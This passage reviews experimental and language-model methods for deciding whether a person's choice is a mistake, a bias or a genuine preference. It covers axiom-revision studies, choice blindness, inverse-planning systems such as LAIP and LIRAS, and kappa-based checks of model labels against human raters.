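A subject who has accepted a rule may feel bound by it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, avoided this problem by never asking subjects to accept a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with outcomes stated as the amount they could spend each year from age 65. The same choice appeared on different screens in different forms, such as a gamble that played out in steps and a single gamble with the same overall chances. Among the students who attended both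 sessions, 26% initially answered these two screens differently.

The experimenters then showed each student both answers together and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both questions or to choose differently. The student could change one answer, switch both or keep both. About half the time, the two answers already agreed. These placebo cases measured how often people change an answer just because someone offers them the chance. Students revised 46.0% of the pairs that conflicted and 1.9% of those that agreed.

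Two to four weeks later, 237 students came back and repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies they showed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. The students did not become noticeably more or less cautious on average, though the estimates are rough. The variance in their answers due to response error fell by 70%. Most of what they corrected in caution therefore looks more like random error than a bias in one direction.

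One kind of inconsistency did not decline. It violated the axiom that, roughly, a choice should not depend on what might have happened instead. Students still cared about what might have happened after they saw the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues treat this as the one exception to their finding that violations were mostly mistakes. The students' concern resembles the regret that could lead someone to pick the dominated lottery discussed earlier, and its persistence suggests that people are willing to defend such feelings when asked.

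### A redesign that reversed the result

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the Ohio experiment had made the axioms look too good, so they changed the design to give people more opportunity to reject them. They tested four of the axioms in Bonn, with 237 students in the main comparison.

| | Ohio experiment | Bonn experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on offer | Six axioms, six reversed axioms, six meaningless rules | Four axioms |
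| Name for a rule | "Rule" | "Choice assistant" |
| Lottery problems | Mostly known to trip people up | Chosen so that avoiding regret could be a reason to break the axiom |
| Who could revise | Subjects who had accepted an axiom and broken it | Everyone |
| How they revised | One conflict at a time | All choices bearing on an axiom together |
| Explanation | The choices were inconsistent with the rule | The assistant would have chosen differently |

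A violation counted as a mistake if the subject ended up wanting to follow the axiom and doing so, and as intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Testing 237 students on four axioms gave 948 cases. In 59% of them, the student never broke the axiom, and another 16% were too muddled to label. In the remaining 25%, about 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance, where the two were about equal.

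Part of the gap between the experiments arises because they count different people. A student who rejects an axiom, breaks it and stands by the choice is the clearest example of someone with a different preference, but the Ohio experiment gave such students no chance to revise. When Herweg and colleagues dropped them from the Bonn data, the intentional share fell from about 75% to about 45% for transitivity and consistency, from 91% to 63% for branch independence, and from 45% to 13% for dominance.

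But differences in counting and display do not fully explain the reversal. In a 2024 version of the paper, Herweg and colleagues applied their own method to the Ohio data. Even if every violation by someone who had turned the axiom down was intentional, about two-thirds of the clear violations in Ohio would still be mistakes. They also showed another 112 students the Bonn lotteries in the Ohio format, which does not show how the payoffs of two lotteries line up. Under the Ohio counting method, these students dropped the axiom in 36% of conflicts and changed their lottery choices in 11%, compared with 14% and 44% for the same four axioms in Ohio.

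Neither experiment tested the other changes one at a time. The absurd rules in Ohio probably made the axioms look sensible by contrast. The 112 students, who saw no absurd rules, accepted the four axioms 64% of the time, compared with 85% in Ohio. Calling the axioms "assistants" rather than "rules" may have contributed to the difference. Seeing all the relevant choices together may also have helped students notice that they regularly broke an axiom and were happy to do so.

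The choice of lottery problems may matter most. The dominance problem in the table above hides the better lottery, so people who choose the worse one have probably misread the problem. In the Bonn problems, people can offer some defense for choosing the worse lottery. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower the share of mistakes by choosing different problems, so neither 70% nor 30% is an estimate of how often people are mistaken in daily life.

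The Bonn figure for intentional violations is also less reliable than it looks. Students changed their minds about the axiom in only 29% of those violations. In the rest, they turned it down at both the start and the end, but a tired student who clicked through without changing anything would have produced the same result. Turning down an axiom also doesn't have to mean disagreeing with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to hand over the choice.

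### Three tests that do not ask for a revision

An experimenter can look for signs that the original choice went wrong, rather than ask people to reconsider it. Bernheim and colleagues compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

In a typical task, people chose between $16 for certain and a 50% chance of $30. The gamble is worth $15 on average, so the sure amount pays a dollar more. In other tasks the sure amount was $14, a dollar less. Someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time, but people took it in 74% of these tasks, which is surprisingly cautious when so little money is at stake. When the experimenters divided all the chances by five, making the choice a 20% chance of $16 or a 10% chance of $30, people chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often. This shift, called the common ratio effect,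 violates expected utility theory. The question was whether the caution and the common ratio effect are mistakes or preferences.

The most direct test is whether people understood the task. Before choosing, they filled in a table of the chances and prizes for each option, and they got 11% of the tables wrong. If caution came from misreading the task, it should have been more common in those cases, but people took the sure amount 75% of the time when their tables were right and 67% when they were wrong. The common ratio effect was also larger when the tables were right, at 15 points compared with 8. By this test, neither the caution nor the common ratio effect is a mistake.

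Another test is to look for the same pattern in a task where it can only be a mistake. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described lotteries as sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. In the lottery, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In what Oprea calls the lottery's deterministic mirror, the experimenter opens every box and pays the average, which in this example is always $22.50. Attitudes to risk cannot affect what a mirror is worth, so anyone who values it at another amount has made a mistake.

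People valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries, even though mirrors involve no chance. In lotteries, they overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, did the reverse with losses, and gave losses extra weight. The same patterns appeared with mirrors, and the people who showed them most strongly there tended to show them most strongly in lotteries. Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth, and that they reveal little about people's taste for risk.

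Bernheim and colleagues built risk-free versions of their tasks, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.5 × $30. They also asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The three tests gave conflicting results.

| Test | Verdict on caution and the common ratio effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Not mistakes | Misses people who read the task correctly and then choose badly |
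| Matching patterns | Mistakes | People may think the risk-free task is risky |
| Confidence | Choices without these patterns are the suspect ones | Low confidence often reflects doubt about luck, or a near tie |

Each risk-free task has a correct answer, so these tasks revealed a weakness in the understanding test. Many people filled in the table correctly and still took the smaller amount. The test may miss at least as many poor choices when risk is involved, so passing it does not show that a person's caution is a preference rather than a mistake.

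Matching patterns between risky and risk-free tasks can make preferences look like mistakes. Someone who takes a risk-free task for a lottery will treat it like one, so their choices in the two tasks will match even if every lottery choice was a preference. Such confusion would also explain why the same people show the patterns in both settings. When Bernheim and colleagues looked at choices where people were not confused, caution and the common ratio effect stayed strong in the risky tasks and shrank sharply in the risk-free ones. This does not refute Oprea's results, which concern partly different patterns, but it shows that a match is not enough to call a choice a mistake.

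Bernheim and colleagues worry more about false positives, where a test flags a genuine preference as a mistake, than about mistakes that a test misses. Another test may catch a missed mistake, but no later test restores a preference that has been discarded, and someone may use the supposed mistake to justify overruling a free choice. When mistakes are uncommon, false positives can also make up a large share of what a test flags. Suppose 20 of 100 choices are mistakes, and a test catches half of them while wrongly flagging one in ten of the others. It flags 10 mistakes and 8 preferences, so nearly half of the flagged choices are genuine preferences.

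The argument depends on having another good test to catch the missed mistakes. The understanding test missed many, and the two broader tests were unreliable. False positives may still be the worse problem, but missed mistakes also do harm, because a machine that learns from the remaining choices would treat them as things the person wants.

### How a person's own verdict can mislead

Asking people directly can also produce false positives, because they may take back a choice that was right for them. When an experimenter sets out a rule and points to a conflict, some people will assume that the rule is right. Results for reversed axioms suggest how common this is. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of their experiment online with 500 people, focusing on the independence axiom and its reverse. People who had accepted the real axiom and broken it changed their lottery choices to fit it 31% of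 the time, and the figure was the same for the reversed axiom. Some of these people may have misunderstood the rule they had accepted, but if people change their choices as often to fit a bad rule as a good one, the changes cannot show that their original choices were mistakes.

People with below-average scores on a short reasoning test changed their lottery choices to fit the real axiom more often than they dropped the axiom (36% of cases against 17%). Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use an axiom to settle choices they find hard. One participant switched all the lottery choices that broke the rule, and remarked that they were the ones "that troubled me most to choose". If the participant was nearly indifferent between the options, switching is weak evidence that the first answers were wrong.

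People also like to appear consistent. The placebo cases in the Cornell experiment do not measure this, because the answers in them already agreed. A better check would take two answers that have good reason to differ, such as coffee on a working morning and tea before bed, and present them in the same way as a real conflict. If many people made those match too, the experimenter would know that some of the other revisions came from a wish to look consistent.

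Waiting before asking again reduces the pressure of the moment, but gives people's tastes time to change. A man who bought a drum kit at 20 may call it a waste of money at 30 because he no longer likes drumming, but that does not make the purchase a mistake. Tastes probably change little in the few weeks between two sessions about lotteries, but they may change a lot between an important decision and a later interview about it. In everyday life, people usually also know how their decisions turned out, whereas the subjects in Ohio and Bonn revised their choices before any lottery was played.

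Finally, people may endorse choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other one. People noticed only a minority of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had picked a face they had turned down, sometimes citing a feature that only that face had.

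A fluent explanation therefore doesn't prove that the person wanted what they are defending. The finding also makes accurate records important. Professional annotators who compare chatbot answers make many similar judgments quickly, and if a database stores one of them in reverse, the annotator may well defend the reversed judgment when asked to confirm it.

### A protocol for collecting endorsements

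An investigator who wants to use people's own verdicts as reference labels for everyday actions could guard against most of these problems with the following steps. Each step is meant to address a weakness in the experiments above, but the sequence as a whole is untested.

1. **Record the action early.** Write down what the person did, the alternative, and what they knew at the time, if possible before anyone knows how it turned out.
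2. **Ask before showing the record.** Have the person say what they did, what they were trying to do and what the options were. If their account conflicts with the record, find out which is right or discard the case.
3. **Get a verdict without any argument.** Ask whether they would do the same again knowing only what they knew then.
4. **Make both cases.** Give the best argument for the alternative and the best argument for what they did, in random order, and have them explain each one back.
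5. **Ask again, with no default.** Let them choose between keeping the action, taking the alternative, calling it a near tie and saying they don't know. Avoid words such as "inconsistent" and "mistake".
6. **Include controls.** For some actions, replace the argument for the alternative with a deliberately poor one. Also include actions that nobody suspects of being mistakes.
7. **Keep sessions short.** Vary the order of the actions, so that tiredness does not always affect the same ones.
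8. **Return after a few weeks.** Repeat the question. If the answer has changed, ask whether the person now thinks they were wrong at the time or has come to want something else.

Suppose a woman pays €90 for a three-year warranty on a washing machine. When asked what she bought, she says it covers all repairs for three years, and does not mention that the shop already covers the first two years for free. The receipt said so, but she misread it. When the investigator points this out, she says she would not have paid €90 for one extra year, and she still says so a month later. Buying the warranty was a mistake, and an error if she does not usually misread such things.

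Suppose instead that she knew about the free cover. The investigator explains that a repair in the third year would cost less than €90 on average, and she explains this back correctly. She still wants the warranty, because she hates unexpected bills. If she says so again a month later, the label is "preference", even if the machine never broke down. If she gives up the warranty after the first good argument but wants it back a month later, the label is "cannot tell".

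The controls show how far to trust the labels as a whole. If 40 of 100 people take back an action after a good argument and 15 of a similar 100 do so after a poor one, suggestion could account for as many as 15 of the 40. So a language model that disagrees with some of those 40 labels might be right about those people.

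## Asking a language model for the label

Finding out what someone endorses takes a careful interview and another one weeks later. A language model can label an action as a mistake or a preference in seconds from a written description. How good the label is depends partly on the investigator, who decides what the description contains, including whether it gives the person's own reasons. The investigator also decides whether the model names a label or supplies numbers for a calculation, and whether it may answer "cannot tell".

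### One chess move against two opponents

Armstrong's test of GPT-3 grew out of an objection by Stuart Russell. In 1997, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Taken literally, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Russell thought this ridiculous and questioned whether the theorem mattered in practice. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but he had played chess against his young daughter and tried to lose without making it obvious, and he sometimes won because she missed the trick he had left her.

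Armstrong then gave GPT-3 two short stories about Kasparov playing chess and asked for its best guess at whether Kasparov really wanted to win. In both, Kasparov moves his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. In one story he is playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and in the other he is playing his young daughter, whom he wants to encourage. GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to beat Deep Blue, and that he probably cared more about his daughter enjoying the game than about winning it. These answers imply different labels for the same move, which was an error against Deep Blue but may have been what Kasparov intended against his daughter.

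This pair of prompts shows that a language model can take context into account as most people would, without anyone writing a rule about prize money or children. It does not show how often a model gets such cases right, because Armstrong picked examples that are obvious to people and tried only a few. The stories also made the task easier, since both stated that the move was poor and the second stated what Kasparov was trying to do for his daughter. A harder test would describe only the players, the stakes and the position, and would include some fathers who play to win.

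The same prompt can also produce a different answer next time. In *Randomness in large language models*, Vilhuber (2026) traces this to several causes. Models usually pick their words partly at random, companies update them without notice, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change the result. Users can often switch off the deliberate randomness, but not the rest. Vilhuber concludes that researchers should treat each output as a draw from a distribution. If a model would call an action an error in 70 of 100 requests, someone who asks once has a 30% chance of recording a different label. Asking many times fixes that problem, but it only measures how stable the label is, since a model can consistently give the wrong one.

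### What to put in the description

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what the context contributes in the chess example. Suppose Kasparov plays a poor move with probability 0.1 if he wants to win and 0.6 if he does not. These numbers and the starting probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| | Against Deep Blue | Against his daughter |
|---|---|---|
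| Probability that he wants to win, before the move | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| He wants to win and plays the poor move | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| He does not want to win and plays the poor move | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Probability that he wants to win, after the move | 0.099 / 0.105 = 0.94 | 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04 |

The move is equally strong evidence in both games, so the difference comes only from the starting probability, or prior. The prior has to come from knowing what champions, prizes and daughters mean to people, which the move itself can't show, and a language model can supply that knowledge.

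Enough poor moves could outweigh even a strong prior. If each counted as independent evidence, three poor moves against Deep Blue would lower the probability that Kasparov wanted to win from 0.99 to 0.31. But a tired player makes several poor moves in a row, so a labeller who treats them as independent will too soon suspect him of throwing the game.

Context can also change how likely an action is under each explanation. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, gave 1,554 people short stories in which, for example, two people bite from the same burrito. Readers inferred a stronger desire for the food when the pair had a formal relationship, because sharing a burrito with a coworker is uncomfortable and the pair must have wanted the food enough to do it anyway. When readers had to guess the relationship instead, they treated the shared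 burrito as weaker evidence of closeness if a knife was hard to get. A description for a labelling model should therefore include who the people are to each other, what else they could have done, and how much trouble the alternatives would have been.

The description of a decision given to the model should usually stop at the moment of the decision and leave out how things turned out. *Twin-2K-500*, a 2025 dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a repeat of a classic experiment on outcome bias. Participants read about a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation, and rated the decision from −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent). The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the stated risk of the operation was lower in the version where the patient died (2% instead of 8%). A model that learned from human writing may well judge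 decisions by their results too.

### Whether to include the person's reasons

People's accounts of their choices can contain facts that an onlooker lacks, such as what they thought the options were. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff, 2026) tested whether language models can find people's reasons in what they write. In a Berlin laboratory, 86 people each made 20 choices between two lotteries, and one of the choices counted for real money. After each choice they typed how and why they had made it, typically in about 27 words of German.

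The researchers had listed 47 possible reasons, each written both as a sentence and as a formula for computing which lottery the reason favors. One problem offered a 0.1% chance of €6,000 or a 0.2% chance of €3,000. Someone who goes by the larger prize takes the first lottery, and someone who goes by the better chance of winning takes the second.

Fuławka and his co-authors first tested whether eight models could identify which lottery each reason favored. The best, an open model called Qwen3-235B-A22B, was right over 96% of the time. It then read the participants' texts and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that the writer had used each reason. The researchers instructed it to ignore any mention of which lottery the person had picked. They counted every reason rated 80 or higher, usually about seven per choice. In 95% of cases, most of these reasons favored the lottery the person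 had chosen.

The study sorted reasons and did not label mistakes. The 95% also measures agreement with the choices, not with how a human reader sorted the same texts. Several reasons often favor the same lottery, so the model could pick out the wrong ones and still match the choice.

The scoring also doesn't allow for slips by participants. If a reason favored the lottery that the person turned down, the researchers assumed the person could not have used it, and counted a high rating as the model's failure. But someone who writes that they went for the better chance of winning, and took the 0.1% lottery, may have misread the numbers or clicked on the wrong one. For a labeller, such a mismatch is among the best signs of an error. Clear mismatches were rare, making up at most 3.6% of the 1,720 choices, or about 60, after allowing for the choices where the model found no reason, which scored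 as half right. Someone could reread those 60 texts to see how many were slips by the participant and how many were misreadings by the model.

People's stated reasons can also mislead the model. People write them after choosing, and the choice blindness experiments showed that people can fluently defend a choice they never made. A model that sees a fluent explanation may call almost any action a preference. An investigator can check for this by asking the model to label the action with and without the reasons. If the labels differ, the investigator can see whether the reasons include a new fact, such as a misread price, or only a justification.

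Some details of the Berlin prompts should also help with labelling mistakes. Fuławka and colleagues got better results when they asked about each reason in a separate request, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The model made up less when it first had to check whether a reason could apply to the problem. It also used the confidence scale better when the prompt explained what the midpoint meant.

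### Working backward from a model of the person

The simplest way to get a label is to ask for it directly, perhaps after showing the model rival explanations of the action, or by asking which of two actions looks more biased. Another way is inverse planning, a method from cognitive science. It starts with a model of how a person with certain preferences and beliefs would act, and works backward from what they did. For a possible preference h and an observed action a,

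P(h | a) ∝ P(a | h) × P(h)

Here P(h) is the prior, P(a | h) is how likely the preference makes the action, and ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The chess calculation is a small example.

Researchers used to write the possible preferences and the probabilities by hand, which limited the method to small artificial worlds. A language model can supply both. A reader of Armstrong's chess post gave a reason to use models this way. People describe behavior well but rarely write down the true goal behind it, because goals are hard to put into words. A language model may therefore be better at predicting what someone with a given goal would do than at naming the goal.

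Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a system of this kind called LAIP. It works as follows:

1. The language model lists possible preferences, such as "Japanese food first, then Chinese, then Mexican", and each gets a prior.
2. For each preference, the model considers the person's situation and estimates how likely each available action is.
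3. After the person acts, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the preferences that made the action likely and lowers the others.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for the next action.

In one test, a simulated diner can see an open Chinese restaurant but walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view. It is closed, so the diner goes back and eats Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. GPT-4o had to divide its confidence among 20 possible preferences, so an even split would have given each one 5%. It gave the right one 48.4% with LAIP, 11.9% when told to reason step by step, and 1.2% when asked directly. With two other prompting methods, GPT-4o became more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food, which is what the diner ended up eating.

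Another test involved Alice, a simulated office worker who likes Thai and Indian food. In three of her four meal choices, illness or a lack of options led her to eat something else. LAIP assigned 37% of its confidence to a preference for Thai and Indian food. Direct prompting assigned 5% to that preference and 62% to a preference for plain or comfort food. A labeller who makes the same mistake would record what people eat when they are ill or have few options as what they prefer.

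Gelpí and colleagues also tried 300 scenarios in which the model has to work out what a person searching an apartment is looking for. LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. But when the searcher had a false belief about where things were, LAIP scored only 46.6%, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4 alone and 76.7% for people. This result matters most for labelling, because false beliefs are one of the most common causes of mistakes.

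Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, relied more on ordinary software. In their system, LIRAS, a language model turns a description and some pictures into a small program that specifies the surroundings, the possible actions, and what the person might want or believe. A separate inference program then does the inverse planning. They compared the system's answers with human judgments on puzzles such as guessing which gem a player in a maze is after.

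Across nine measures, LIRAS's correlation with the human judgments averaged 0.77. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that answered directly, averaged 0.63, but it did better than LIRAS on three of the nine. The inference program was essential to LIRAS's performance. When the language model wrote the same kind of program but answered the questions itself, its correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

Chen and colleagues fixed the form of the calculation in advance and used a language model to think of what else the two people could have done. The model then scored each option for how well it met their goal, how much effort it took, and how much it exposed them to each other. The cost of an action is the effort plus the discomfort, where

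discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

The risk is the exposure score, I is the closeness of the relationship from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly closeness reduces discomfort. If sharing a burrito has a risk of 10 and γ is 1, the discomfort is 1 for a couple with closeness 0.9 and 9 for coworkers with closeness 0.1, so coworkers who share it must want the burrito more. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's average judgments. The researchers fitted its weights to human answers but tested it on stories left out of the fitting. Without the discomfort term, its inferences about desire hardly changed with the relationship.

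Explicit calculation may help newer models less. When Gelpí and her co-authors had software do the arithmetic instead of the language model, some of the smaller models improved but GPT-4o did not. All the models in these comparisons are now well behind the best, and o3 was already close to LIRAS on most of the maze puzzles. Explicit calculation also lets an investigator who doubts a label see which number produced it and what happens if that number changes.

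### Where a mistake enters the calculation

These systems were built to infer what people want, not to output "error" or "bias". They account for mistakes only through their assumptions about the planner. The ideal planner that Gelpí and her co-authors used as a standard makes a random move 1% of the time, and it can hold a false belief, such as expecting a closed restaurant to be open. Ying and colleagues also allow false beliefs and treat other mistakes as random noise. Chen's model does not represent slips separately, so it would infer that a man who absent-mindedly bit into a coworker's burrito wanted it badly.

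*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model built by hand, without a language model, in which a mistake can occur at three stages.

| Stage | What goes wrong in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The person briefly swaps the goal for a similar one | Stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear" |
| Plan | The person looks only a few steps ahead | Uses up a key and so locks the gem they want out of reach |
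| Action | The person occasionally does something they did not plan | Puts a block down in the wrong place |

People who watched the player waste the key still recognized which gem the player wanted, and the three-stage model identified the same gem. A model that allowed only random noise in the actions switched its prediction to another gem, the only one the player could still reach without a key. Across all the examples, the three-stage model's predictions correlated with the viewers' judgments at about 0.86.

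The researchers also asked viewers whether they had seen a mistake. Nobody reported one where there was none. In the maze, 81% noticed a mistake, and in the word puzzle, 70% did. But viewers of the word puzzle correctly identified slips in the actions only 20% of the time. They often knew what the player wanted but couldn't say what had gone wrong. Good results at inferring goals, such as those of LAIP and LIRAS, are therefore not evidence that a system can label mistakes.

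Inverse planning can produce a label only if its list of explanations includes ways of failing as well as preferences. The table compares three explanations of why the man who means to stop at the pharmacy drives straight home, again with made-up numbers.

| Explanation | Label | Prior | Chance of driving past each time | After one miss | After three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to stop and rarely forgets | Error | 85% | 10% | 40% | 1% |
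| Wants to stop, but habit usually takes him home | Bias | 10% | 80% | 37% | 50% |
| Does not want to stop | Preference | 5% | 100% | 23% | 49% |

After one miss, error is slightly more likely than bias. After three, a one-off error is no longer believable, and bias and preference are almost equally likely. Further misses would slowly favor preference, because a man who doesn't want to stop drives past every time. Other kinds of evidence, such as whether he turns the car around when he remembers, would distinguish bias from preference much better.

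If the language model's list of explanations leaves out the habit, and the habit's 10% goes to the first explanation, then after three misses the calculation gives a 98% chance that he does not want to stop. Bayes' rule can only compare the explanations on the list, so an investigator should check which ways of failing the list includes before trusting the label.

### Letting the model answer "cannot tell"

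If a model has to choose between error, bias and preference, it will choose one even when the description doesn't contain the facts needed to decide. Allowing the answer "cannot tell" avoids this, but models can give that answer too often or too rarely.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model overusing the answer that a story is unclear. In the story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in and calls them horrible. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is that she didn't. If she didn't know, her remark was a mistake, but if she did, she may have meant to be rude. GPT-4 recognized that the remark would hurt Jill, but often answered that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. When asked instead whether it was more likely that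 Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time.

The inference was the same in both versions, and only the wording of the question changed the label from "cannot tell" to "error". GPT-4's first answer is also defensible, since the story doesn't state what Lisa knew. Whether that answer counts as a failure depends on how sure a labeller should be before choosing a label, and the investigator has to set that standard in the prompt.

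A smaller model, LLaMA2-70B, scored better than people on the original question. But the expected answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model could get full marks by giving that answer for every story. Follow-up tests led Strachan and colleagues to suspect that LLaMA2 had done something like this. A labelling model with the same tendency would label deliberate insults as mistakes, and a test of only innocent remarks would not reveal the problem.

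More recent models have tended to answer when they should not. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 models questions that have no definite answer, for instance because they omit a necessary fact or start from a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models that they could distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even though they failed to say in their answers that a problem was unsolvable. If models can also tell when a person's action is too ambiguous to label, a clearer prompt might get them to answer "cannot tell" in some of the cases where they now don't. Neither study tested labels for mistakes, and newer models may behave differently.

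An investigator can test a labelling model for both problems with pairs of descriptions. One description of the woman who bought the washing machine warranty could include the fact that she misread the receipt, and the other could leave it out. A good model should label the first "mistake" and the second "cannot tell". If it gives both the same label, it is either ignoring the misreading in the first or assuming it in the second.

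The investigator can also ask for a probability for each label and decide separately how high it must be to accept the label. In the pharmacy example, 50% for bias and 49% for preference is much more useful than the word "bias", because the investigator can see that the man might either welcome a reminder from a machine or find it a nuisance. Armstrong suggested also asking the model how someone could check its answer and what other information it would need. For the man who drives past the pharmacy, a good reply would be to ask him whether he still needs the prescription.

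## Checking the labels against human raters

An investigator can test a model's labels by giving the same descriptions to human raters and counting how often the answers match. But if few of the actions are mistakes, a model can match the raters most of the time without using the descriptions, by labeling every action a preference.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose raters label 15 of 100 actions as mistakes and the other 85 as preferences. A model that always answers "preference" agrees with them on 85 actions. Another model flags 15 actions as mistakes, including 8 of the raters' 15, so it agrees with them on 86 actions.

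| | Raters say "mistake" | Raters say "preference" |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "mistake" | 8 | 7 |
| Model says "preference" | 7 | 78 |

This model agrees with the raters on 86 actions, only one more than the model that never flags anything. Raw agreement therefore hardly distinguishes a model that finds half the mistakes from one that finds none.

Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

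κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of actions on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. For the model that always outputs "preference", both p_o and p_e are 0.85, so kappa is 0. For the other model, the chance that both labels are "mistake" is 0.15 × 0.15, and the chance that both are "preference" is 0.85 × 0.85. These add up to 0.745, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.45.

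Kappa also depends on how common mistakes are in the sample. If a model correctly labels 95% of mistakes and 95% of preferences, its kappa is 0.90 when half of the actions are mistakes. When only one in a hundred is a mistake, its kappa falls to 0.26, because most of the actions it labels as mistakes are then preferences. An investigator who tests a model on an even mix of mistakes and preferences will get a higher kappa than they would by testing it on the actions from a typical week of someone's life.

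### How well raters agree with each other

A model cannot agree with every rater when the raters disagree with each other, so the investigator also needs to know the kappa between raters. For biases in medical decisions, agreement can be hardly better than chance. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) recruited 37 physicians who were already familiar with the subject, as members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. The physicians read eight accounts of how a doctor had investigated a patient's illness and picked out the cognitive biases from a list. Kappa for whether a particular bias was present ranged from 0.000 to 0.044.

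The physicians read about someone else's actions and judged whether a bias lay behind them, which is much the same task a labelling model faces. Some of the disagreement may be about which bias to name. A doctor who sticks with an early diagnosis could be anchoring on it, looking only for evidence that supports it, or ending the search too soon. Raters who name different biases might still agree that the doctor made a mistake, and that broader label is enough for many purposes.

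But if the investigator needs to know which bias it was, these raters can't provide a reference label. A model that agreed with each physician as much as the physicians agreed with each other would have a kappa near 0, so its labels would be useless even though it performed at a human level.

The physicians responded strongly to how the case ended. They reported an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis.

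Other medical raters also judge decisions by their outcomes. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored trainees' decisions from 1 to 10, with 5 or less meaning insufficient. Each case came in two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

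*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* found the same effect in three of four cases among 191 participants, mostly emergency physicians. The exception was a headache case designed to show excellent care. Outcomes may therefore affect judgments less when a decision is clearly good, but a labelling model is most useful for decisions that are hard to judge.

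An outcome can be legitimate evidence about a doctor's reasoning, since careless doctors probably make more wrong diagnoses. But when the description already covers what the doctor did and knew, the outcome should add little, and certainly not enough to double the number of biases identified.

Outcome bias can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose half the decisions in a test turn out badly, and the raters label a random 80% of those as mistakes, along with a random 20% of the decisions that turn out well. If a model independently does the same, its kappa with the raters will be 0.36, although both sets of labels depend only on the outcome. The investigator should therefore hide the outcome from the raters as well as from the model.

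### Biases in written arguments

Agreement was much higher in a study of online arguments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to look for eight cognitive biases in 1,532 comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Two human raters then checked a sample of 400 labels. Kappa was 0.835 between the raters, and 0.895 and 0.920 between the model and each rater.

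These labels describe texts rather than actions, and the texts came from AI accounts that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run on the forum. Even a person who writes a biased argument may not be biased. Someone who relies on one vivid anecdote may be making the mistake of overrating anecdotes, or may know that anecdotes prove little and deliberately use one because they persuade readers.

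The way Jaidka and Ahmed collected the ratings also favored agreement. The raters saw the model's label and marked it right or wrong instead of labeling each comment from scratch, and a rater who is unsure or in a hurry is likely to leave a label alone. This may be why each rater agreed with the model more than the raters agreed with each other, since each rater's labels began as a copy of the model's.

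The published percentages imply that one rater rejected 21 of the model's labels and the other rejected 16, but that both rejected only 2 of the same labels. If the rejected labels were clear errors, the raters should have caught many of the same ones. Either most of the rejections were matters of opinion, or each rater missed many errors that the other noticed. Having raters label the comments without seeing the model's answers could show which explanation is right.

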